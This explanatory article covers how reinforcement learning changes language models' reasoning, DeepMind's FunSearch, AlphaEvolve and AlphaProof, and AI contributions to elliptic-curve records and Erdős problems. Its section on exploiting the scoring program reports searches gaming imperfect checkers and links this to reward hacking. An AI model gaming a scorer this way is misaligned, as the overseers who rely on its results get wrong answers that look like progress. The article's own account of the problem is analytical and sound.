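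Training that rewarded only complete solutions achieved nothing, because no attempt earned a reward. Rewarding the fraction of test cases that a program passed gave the model something to learn from, but the rate of complete solutions remained below 0.01%. The team used this partial credit as a warm-up, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more steps before rising abruptly, and the final model solved essentially every test puzzle.

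This is the clearest case of training extending a model's abilities, and partial credit made it possible. But the same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution. In a separate test on simulations of bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could combine familiar skills but still scored near zero on cases that needed a qualitatively new idea. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics.

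*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) looked more closely at what training needs to get started. The tasks used two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit (wrapping around after 9, so that 9 becomes 2). Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each problem. After identical reinforcement learning, two models still solved none, while the third, Google's Gemma, solved 48% with a single attempt at each.

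Gemma apparently succeeded where other models failed because it had a few early successes for reinforcement learning to build on. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the failed models, already had each of the component skills, but reinforcement learning worked only after the model saw 100 worked examples of problems that combined them. Training then raised its pass@1 from 6% to 45% and its pass@64 from 18% to 48%.

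Researchers disagree about whether even that experience is necessary. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned the functions f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)). *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result on chains of algebra problems. Training helped models that had seen two-part chains solve longer ones, but it did not help models that had seen no chains. Gemma suggests that models which seem never to combine skills may occasionally do so on the training problems, which could explain the conflict.

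Feedback on intermediate steps can also supply the missing training signal. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced a target solution only about 0.5% of the time, and rewarding only complete success did not improve the rate. Rewarding each correct step raised it to nearly 50%. This result supports process supervision, but the step rewards were accurate, and an open problem has no known solution from which to derive them.

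In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models with help from a stronger teacher model. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 on competition mathematics by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method brings a model closer to its teacher's ability, so it is of limited help on problems that no teacher can solve.

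### How coverage can fall while ability grows

Average pass@k can also hide new abilities, because a model may learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. With eight attempts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of about 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's attempts on a few approaches.

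In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Under GRPO, a group of answers that are all wrong provides no training signal, but here a wrong answer had a reward of −1, so training could still steer the model away from what it had tried.

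Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They find that hard problems extend a model's abilities the most, but long training on them makes it forget easier ones. In a subject the base model already knows well, the forgetting can outweigh the gain. In fully controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains in pass@128 only when the base model had room to improve and the training problems were difficult but still within its reach.

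### Long tasks with tools

Many systems that work on open problems are agents, and the evidence that training adds ability is somewhat stronger for agents. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved five that the base model failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model solved. On 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training and allowed no tool, it gained three and lost three. These differences are too small to be strong evidence by themselves.

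In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, even though their individual decisions were not generally better. From the same starting point in a programming task, the trained model made the better next move in only 46.8% of cases, but this rose to 67.3% just after a mistake. Its advantage came from recovering from mistakes and carrying on, and it shrank or disappeared when the agent was allowed only a few turns.

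The base model gave the trained agent's individual actions probabilities similar to those it gave its own. But the small differences between the two models multiplied over a whole successful run, making the trained model's probability for the full text about e²²⁸, or 10⁹⁹, times the base model's. The difference in success rates is far smaller, because many other texts could also have succeeded. Even so, a long solution can consist entirely of plausible steps and still be one the base model would almost never write.

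### Where the dispute stands

By late 2026 it was hard to defend either simple position, that training adds ability the base model lacked or that it never does. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics with known answers mostly sharpens the model, making it more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, and often loses rare solutions. Training can also help a model solve problems that were out of its reach in practice, when partial credit, worked examples or suitable easier problems help it get started. Some of the disagreement is over what to call sharpening. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, use the term even though the pass@256 of their one-billion-parameter model rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They stress that the base model could already solve nearly all the problems, and that tests of its internal states found no improvement in how it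 represented reasoning errors after training.

None of these experiments compares a leading commercial model with its own base version. The mathematics results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, usually after short training on a few thousand to tens of thousands of problems. They show what reinforcement learning can do under those conditions, but we can't infer from them how much of the ability behind the 2026 results was already in the base models.

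### What the distinction means for an open problem

A language model normally gives every possible next token a nonzero probability. Strictly speaking, then, the base model could already write any proof that fits within its length limit, and training could not add a proof that was impossible before. But as Wu and colleagues point out, many correct solutions are so improbable that no feasible number of attempts would find them, and training can make them likely enough to find.

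If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a proof on each attempt, a thousand attempts have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. If training raises the chance per attempt to one in a thousand, a thousand attempts will find the proof 63% of the time. This is technically sharpening, but it is as good as a new ability for anyone who wants the proof.

Modest improvements at each step can add up to such a change. If a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.35, it completes the proof about once in 1.3 billion attempts. Doubling the probability of each step to 0.7 raises that to about once in 1,250. The model has learned no new step, and a search that finds good steps more reliably could have the same effect without any training. This calculation doesn't apply if the proof depends on an idea that the model has almost no probability of producing.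 The experiments on qualitatively new strategies suggest that reinforcement learning is weakest in such cases.

The improvement also has to come from training on other problems, since a model learns nothing from an open problem on which all its attempts fail. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) finds that training on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones it previously could not, but the experiment used problems with known answers. Nobody can measure in advance how well this will work on an open problem.

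Finally, pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but someone still has to pick out the correct one. In the invented test above, 256 attempts by the base model at the second problem would produce two or three correct solutions and about 253 wrong ones. A majority vote would probably miss the correct ones if the wrong answers agreed with each other. A verifier that accepted every correct solution but also 5% of wrong ones would pass about 13 wrong solutions. A proof checker such as Lean would pass only correct solutions, if the model wrote its proofs formally and the formal statement expressed the problem correctly.

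The value of a high pass@k therefore depends on the verifier. A model that is usually right on the first attempt is better when the verifier is weak, but one that is usually wrong and occasionally tries something unusual may be more useful when the verifier is exact. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the related point that repeated attempts and search help most on problems that a model rarely solves, and that training can put these same problems out of reach. A developer who can check thousands of candidate proofs automatically has good reason to preserve those rare successes, even if accuracy on a single attempt falls somewhat.

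## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof: search with an exact checker

An exact checker lets a search use a model that is usually wrong, and Google DeepMind built three systems on this principle between 2023 and 2025. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that construct mathematical objects, and another program scores each object. In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes the steps of a formal proof and Lean checks them. All three systems continue only from what passes the check.

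FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof don't need a trained step scorer to reject errors. AlphaProof has a network that estimates how promising a partial proof is, but the search uses these estimates only to decide where to look next. A bad estimate wastes computation and may cause the search to miss a proof, but Lean still rejects any false proof. When a process reward model both guides a search and picks the final answer, no exact checker catches its errors.

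### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result is about vectors whose entries are 0, 1 or 2. We add them entry by entry and keep only the remainder after dividing by 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. A cap set is a collection in which no three different vectors add up to zero, and the problem is to find the largest cap set for vectors with n entries.

With n = 2 there are nine vectors, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. We can't add (2,2), because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which equals (0,0) modulo 3. Each of the other four vectors fails in the same way. No cap set for n = 2 has more than four members. The case n = 4 corresponds to the card game Set, in which, as Scientific American explains, players look for combinations based on shape, color, shading and number. The largest collection without a valid combination has 20 of the 81 cards.

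Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 vectors, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch contained 496 of them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of possibilities for n = 8 at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, far too many to try.

In FunSearch, a fixed program starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't break the rule. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. A simple function would give priority 1 to vectors without a 2 and priority 0 to the rest. This produces a set of 4 vectors for n = 2, which is the maximum, but only 8 for n = 3, where the maximum is 9, and only 256 for n = 8.

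The search for better functions works as follows:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier functions from a database, favoring high scores and short code.
2. It shows them to the model in order of score, labeled version 0 and version 1, and asks for version 2.
3. It runs the new function and counts the vectors in the resulting cap set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
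4. It stores the others with their scores and starts again.

FunSearch divides its database of functions into separate groups, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

FunSearch used Codey, a code-writing model that the team did not train further for these problems. The results took on the order of a million samples. Four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 vectors for n = 8. At that rate, someone repeating the experiment would need about 80 runs for a 90% chance of finding one. Checking the set is easy, though. It has 130,816 pairs of vectors, and for each pair a program only has to confirm that the one vector that would bring the sum to zero isn't in the set.

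FunSearch also improved the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the dimension n. If c is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the growth rate is the limit of c^(1/n) as n increases. The best lower bound was 2.2180, and a function found by FunSearch raised it to 2.2184. The team then read the code and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four symmetric groups of three. They restricted the search to constructions with this kind of symmetry and reached 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, and most of it depended on what the team had learned from the first program. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

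FunSearch scores only complete programs, so it isn't a tree-of-thought search. It also uses no process supervision. An ordinary model therefore contributed to new mathematics in 2023 without either method, on a problem where a program could measure small improvements.

### What AlphaEvolve added

AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, uses the same loop with stronger models and larger programs. A comparison in a study by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, lists the main differences:

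| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands are enough |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| What the search optimizes | One score | One or more scores |

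One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve's scheme used complex numbers, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) then gave an equivalent scheme without them.

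Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because a program can divide them into 4 × 4 blocks over and over. The number of multiplications for n × n matrices then grows like n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. (Methods with much smaller exponents exist, but they are impractical.) Here too, a program can check the result exactly, by expanding the 48 products and comparing every coefficient with the definition of matrix multiplication.

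AlphaTensor, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, searched for such schemes directly. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts it with AlphaEvolve, which writes programs that do the searching. Georgiev and colleagues call this "search mode" and used it whenever they only wanted a good construction. Each program gets the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that quickly tests millions of candidates. Early in a run, the best programs tend to search widely, and later ones make small adjustments. Much of the work in this mode is ordinary numerical optimization, which the language model designs.

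AlphaEvolve also found a new arrangement for the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The best known upper bound is 868, so the true number may be much higher. Other groups have continued the search, and *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) cites new bounds in dimensions 18 through 96.

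The scoring for this problem shows why gradual feedback is useful. The team fixed the number of spheres, placed each so that it touched the central one, and let them overlap. Two spheres of radius 1 whose centers are a distance d < 2 apart add a penalty of 2 − d, and the total penalty has to fall to zero. In two dimensions, six circles fit exactly around a central circle, so their penalty is zero. Seven evenly spaced circles overlap their neighbors by about 0.26 each, for a total of 1.85. Any small movement changes the total slightly, so a program can use it to measure progress. Rounding errors may keep the computed penalty of the final arrangement from being exactly zero, but if it is below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument shows that an exact solution exists nearby.

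### The study of 67 problems

In the study, Terence Tao and three coauthors tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved on the best known result for 23 of them, mostly by a little, and matched it for 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short. Some of the problems were already solved, so a match sometimes meant finding an answer already known to be the best possible. The team reported every problem they tried, which makes these figures much more informative than a list of successes.

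Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert working for a few months might have obtained any one of the results, but the team got comparable results in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. For one simple problem, the calls to a cheap model cost a few dollars. The cheap model couldn't find the best constructions for harder problems, but mixing in an occasional suggestion from it sometimes helped a stronger model by adding variety.

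The quality of the results depended heavily on what people put into the prompt. In one problem, the goal is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, the differences within {0, 1, 4, 6} include every number from 1 to 6. A set's score is its size squared, divided by n, so this set scores 16/6, or about 2.667. Lower is better, and the record was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record until the team supplied code for a known family of constructions. It then reached 2.6390.

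An experiment on Nikodym sets is more troubling for open problems. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. For certain q × q grids, mathematicians already knew sets that leave out roughly q^1.5 of the q² points. AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that leave out far fewer. When the team told it that the better size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it quickly found sets that leave out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually matched the known size. On an open problem, researchers can't truthfully give this hint because they don't know what is possible.

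Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when someone who knew the subject used it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues spent only a few hours on preparation in their larger study, but it included many related problems for which they could reuse what they had learned.

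Several of the records didn't last. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound for an exponent that compares sums and differences of sets of integers from 1.14465 to 1.1584, and a mathematician soon raised it to 1.17305. For a problem about functions combined with themselves, AlphaEvolve improved a bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, and a longer AlphaEvolve run reached 0.961. The design also works with models other than Google's. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

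Users can also find things in the programs that they weren't looking for. In October 2025, five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for large values of the d-invariant, a measure of complexity for certain networks of permutations. It produced about 50 lines of code overnight. Quanta Magazine reports that Jordan Ellenberg noticed the program shrank to about five lines when the number of shuffled items was a power of two. By reading those lines, the group found high-dimensional cubes inside the networks, a structure that nobody had noticed in 50 years. The score had rewarded only large d-invariants, and the mathematicians had to work out what the construction meant. Google DeepMind (2026) lists further uses, including better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers and help with some of Erdős's problems.

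### Exploiting the scoring program

A scoring program can apply its rules perfectly and still reward wrong answers if those rules only approximate the problem. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the program tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, but it equals −1 at x = 0.05. An evolutionary search is good at finding such functions because it keeps whatever scores well.

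On the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted, they let AlphaEvolve propose any function and calculated the score by numerical integration, which estimates an area from a limited number of points. Every run ended with a very irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. They later limited similar problems to step functions with a fixed number of equal steps, whose integrals are easy to calculate reliably, and improved several published bounds.

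Tao describes more cases in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*. In one, the team wanted a polygon in which every vertex is equidistant from four other vertices. Their program at first accepted approximately equal distances, so vertices crowded almost on top of each other could pass without solving the problem. Exact arithmetic would prevent this, but it is slower and isn't available for every problem.

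Selection by score is enough to produce cheating, so the language model in these searches may have no representation of it. This is the same failure as reward hacking with a process reward model, but it is easier to repair. Someone who finds the loophole can correct a line of code and run the search again, while a learned scorer may have more such errors than anyone can list. The danger is greatest when the result looks plausible. An impossible score is easy to spot, but the search usually produces small improvements on a record, and a rounding error could account for one of those.

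The construction therefore needs a separate check after the search ends. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that a mathematical result must have either a proof of correctness that a computer can confirm or an expert's certification. The cap set and the matrix scheme easily meet this standard because both are finite and exact.

### The race for elliptic curves of high rank

An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent families of rational solutions it has. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has the solution (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at another rational solution, (129/100, 383/1000). Repeating such constructions produces every rational solution from the first one, so the rank is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions. Nobody knows whether the rank has an upper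 limit.

Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31 in August 2026. In *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, Bischoff credits Claude with beating the record in days. Since then, people using AI have found thousands more curves of rank at least 30 or 31, and three of rank at least 32. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part in the search, estimates that he and others examined about 10¹⁹ curves.

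The evidence for a record is a list of solutions. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page by the mathematician Andrej Dujella, gives the equation of one of the three curves and 32 points on it. A program can confirm exactly that each point satisfies the equation, and a standard calculation shows that the points are independent. The list proves that the rank is at least 32 but doesn't rule out further independent points.

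All the new curves come from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006. He found that slicing a particular surface in the right way produces curves of unusually high rank, which narrows the search to much more promising candidates. For years his surface was the only useful one, but Li has found several others since August. Dujella told Quanta Magazine that "AI is now a real participant in the search" but that two decades ago a human constructed the geometric object behind the records.

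Lewis Combes, one of the discoverers of the third curve of rank at least 32, had half expected a new record every week after the August announcements, which would have suggested that someone had a general method for producing ever higher ranks. Records did not come that often. His collaborator Blair Butler thinks that showing whether ranks are bounded would take a new idea. The race is therefore good evidence that AI makes an existing search much faster, but no evidence that it can supply the kind of idea Elkies had, which the search was not designed to reward.

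### AlphaProof and the tree of proof states

AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean rather than for constructions. The state of a Lean proof at any point lists what the proof may assume and what it still has to show, and a tactic changes that state. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a network with 3 billion parameters reads the state and proposes tactics. Lean runs each tactic, and the search drops those that fail, merges those that lead to the same state, and adds the resulting states to a tree.

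The tree branches where the search can choose between tactics and where a tactic splits a goal into cases. To prove that n² + n is even for every natural number n, one tactic could split the problem into even n and odd n. Another could begin an induction, which leaves a first case and a step from n to n + 1. Either tactic can lead to a proof, so the search has to succeed with only one of them. If it splits the problem into even and odd n, however, it has to prove both cases.

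Long proofs are harder to find than solutions to a puzzle in which one path to the goal is enough, because the search must prove every goal a tactic leaves. If a tactic leaves five goals and the search has an 80% chance of proving each independently, it has only a 33% chance of proving all five. But the goals are separate problems, so the search can keep a proof of one while it tries different approaches to another.

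Besides proposing tactics, the network estimates how many more are needed to finish the proof, and the value of a state is minus that number. When a state has several goals, only the longest branch counts. For example, if a tactic splits a goal into two cases that need 3 and 7 more tactics, the value is −7 after the split and −8 before it, because the split is itself a tactic. Adding the branches would give −10 after the split. Hubert and colleagues chose the longest branch because it favors dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

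The search then uses a version of the Monte Carlo tree search rule to choose what to explore next. It favors tactics that seem likely to lead to a short proof. When several goals must all be proved, it favors the one that looks hardest, because hours spent on four easy cases are mostly wasted if the fifth is false.

AlphaProof also samples more tactics from the network at states the search keeps returning to, since the right step may not be among those the model first proposed. It keeps a single tree for the whole attempt because a prover, unlike a chess program, does not have to commit to a move and can return to any earlier state as long as it has computation left.

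### Training on problems without answers

AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib. The main reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language, often in several ways, into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated statement is still a precise one that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

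AlphaProof's training used only successful proofs and disproofs. When the search found one, the program extracted its tactics and trained the network to propose them in the same states. This is outcome supervision in that a tactic counts as a success only as part of a complete proof or disproof. But it assigns credit more precisely than the training of DeepSeek's R1, which reinforced a whole chain of thought, including the detours. The proofs AlphaProof extracts leave out failed branches, and Lean has checked every remaining step.

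The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and the translation took another 100,000. The main training made the search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 steps of search, while earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more steps. Search found the proofs that the network learned from, and the improved network made the next search more productive.

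Like R1, AlphaProof learns nothing from failed attempts at a theorem it can't prove, so it trains on variants of the theorem. A language model writes simpler and more general versions, possible lemmas, and related statements, and the most promising variants become the basis for more, producing hundreds of thousands of statements for each target. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them, learns from its successes, and keeps retrying the original theorem. Because Lean checks the attempts, no one has to know the answer to any variant. This makes the method suitable for open problems in principle, provided that some variants are both easy enough to prove and useful for the target.

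Hubert and colleagues tested the system on past Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam competition:

| Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

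Increasing the search 360-fold solved about another 11% of the problems. Training on variants solved about 15% more, but used up to 1,000 times as much computation as the longer search. The published figures don't include a tree search with 50 or 500 TPU-days, so they don't show how much of the second gain came from learning and how much from additional computation. With the largest budget, the system solved over 70% of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

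### The 2024 Olympiad and a new theorem

AlphaProof's first public test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver medal score one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems.

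People translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and for these Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 guesses. AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98% for another within ten minutes each, but only 7% for the hardest. Disproving statements was therefore useful even when the aim was to prove one. A year later, general language models reached gold-medal scores with proofs written in ordinary prose, so Lean wasn't necessary for this level of competition mathematics.

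Georgiev and colleagues then used AlphaProof on a new result. A Kakeya set in a finite grid contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. In a three-dimensional grid with p³ points, where p is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of size

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points. The first two terms match the best earlier construction, so the improvement is only in the smaller terms. Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, derived the formula and wrote a proof in prose, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. Getting from discovery to verified theorem involved three AI systems, although people chose the problem, ran each stage and passed the results from one system to the next.

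The same approach didn't get as far in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof for the new construction involved elliptic curves, and AlphaProof couldn't formalize it. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the team checked the proof by hand. They say the three-dimensional proof could be formalized only because it was fairly elementary and Mathlib already contained everything it needed.

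### What each kind of search needs

Program search needs a score that improves gradually. For a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with a count of touching pairs, because the distance score ranks near misses above worse attempts. Most conjectures have no such score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to measure whether one failed proof is closer to success than another.

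Program search also can't show that a better construction is impossible. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that 593 is possible, but failing to find one with 594 doesn't rule it out. An upper bound requires an argument about every arrangement, and the study had no way to get strong upper bounds for kissing numbers from AlphaEvolve. Program search can refute a general conjecture by finding a counterexample, but someone has to add an argument to prove one.

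Formal proof search can establish general statements, but Lean only reports whether a tactic works and what remains to be proved, not whether the proof is getting closer. In program search, the user supplies a graded score, whereas AlphaProof has to learn one, which is its network's estimate of the number of steps remaining. When the target is too hard to prove directly, AlphaProof can start with easier variants. The estimate and the variants help only if earlier proofs have something in common with the proof it needs.

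Someone also has to state the problem in Lean. Experts failed to formalize one of the combinatorics problems from the 2024 Olympiad on the first day. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, AlphaProof's automatic translator got 60% right on its first try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. Such mistakes are harmless in training, but not when the goal is to solve an open problem.

Finally, the library has to contain the relevant concepts. AlphaProof's developers left Olympiad geometry to another system because Mathlib lacked much of what they needed to state the problems. Hubert and colleagues consider this a particular challenge for research, because mathematicians continually add new concepts, while competitions use a fixed set. The limit has since eased because language models can now write the missing definitions and lemmas, as Claude did for Fermat's Last Theorem. People still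 have to check the definitions that a theorem's statement depends on.

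## The Erdős problems: from literature search to new proofs

A general language model can attempt a problem stated in ordinary English, without the scoring program that AlphaEvolve relies on or the Lean statement that AlphaProof starts from. From late 2025, people tested such models on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of questions in letters and more than 1,000 papers, and offered cash prizes for some, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

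Thomas Bloom began his online list of Erdős problems in 2023, for his own use. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems as of October 17, 2026, 576 of them resolved. Most of the problems on the list are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do relatively well, and they range from exercises to famous conjectures. Many are short. Problem 1196, for instance, is about the possible size of primitive sets, sets of whole numbers such as {2, 5, 9, 21} in which no number divides another.

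Bloom warns on the site that the status "open" reflects only his current belief. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI had much effect, 111 problems changed from open to solved, and some of those solutions were years old.

### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney noticed that Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then searched for others, and GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems in all and partial results on 11 more.

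Sellke described the ten as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, went further and posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found papers he personally hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

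The searches were impressive because they found three solutions that a keyword search would probably have missed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* explains that problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations. The solution to problem 515 is in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question and uses different vocabulary. A brief remark between two theorems settled problem 1043 in 1961, and most of the work behind that remark was in an earlier paper in German.

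A model can also reproduce a published proof without naming the source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes. After several wrong arguments, it gave them an elegant proof of a lower bound, and they completed the solution themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, with an identical proof of the lower bound. GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper at once when given a fresh query. A proof without a citation is therefore not evidence of a new idea. Bloom, Terence Tao and others began to post failed literature searches on the site, which at least make it less likely that a published solution exists.

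### The first new solutions

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that the answer was unknown, so they learned to mislead it about the difficulty. (AlphaEvolve had also done better on Nikodym sets after its users told it, truthfully, that a better construction existed.) Price pasted each solution into a new chat, asked the model to check it, and repeated this until he had a solution that seemed to work.

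On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, claiming it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved autonomously. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. By January 4 the pair had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro to problem 728, which concerns divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto then used Harmonic's Aristotle system to produce a version that Lean could check.

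Tao said the problem was solved "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt, and noted that similar results with similar proofs already existed. The theorem was new, but Barreto himself stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human work.

Aristotle was useful because Price, by his own account, doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the models' output. But the pair couldn't use Lean to check whether the result had already been published.

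Tao set up a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to each problem. According to the wiki, by February 2026 AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October, mostly through literature search. At about the same time, a Google DeepMind team counted ten new autonomous solutions, eight full and two partial.

Better results followed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes Tao as saying that the proof reveals a previously undescribed link between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes. Barreto and Price published the result in May with Tao and other mathematicians. That month, a DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems that already had formal statements, for a few hundred dollars per problem.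 If that is the cost of each attempt, each solution cost roughly $10,000 once the failed attempts are included.

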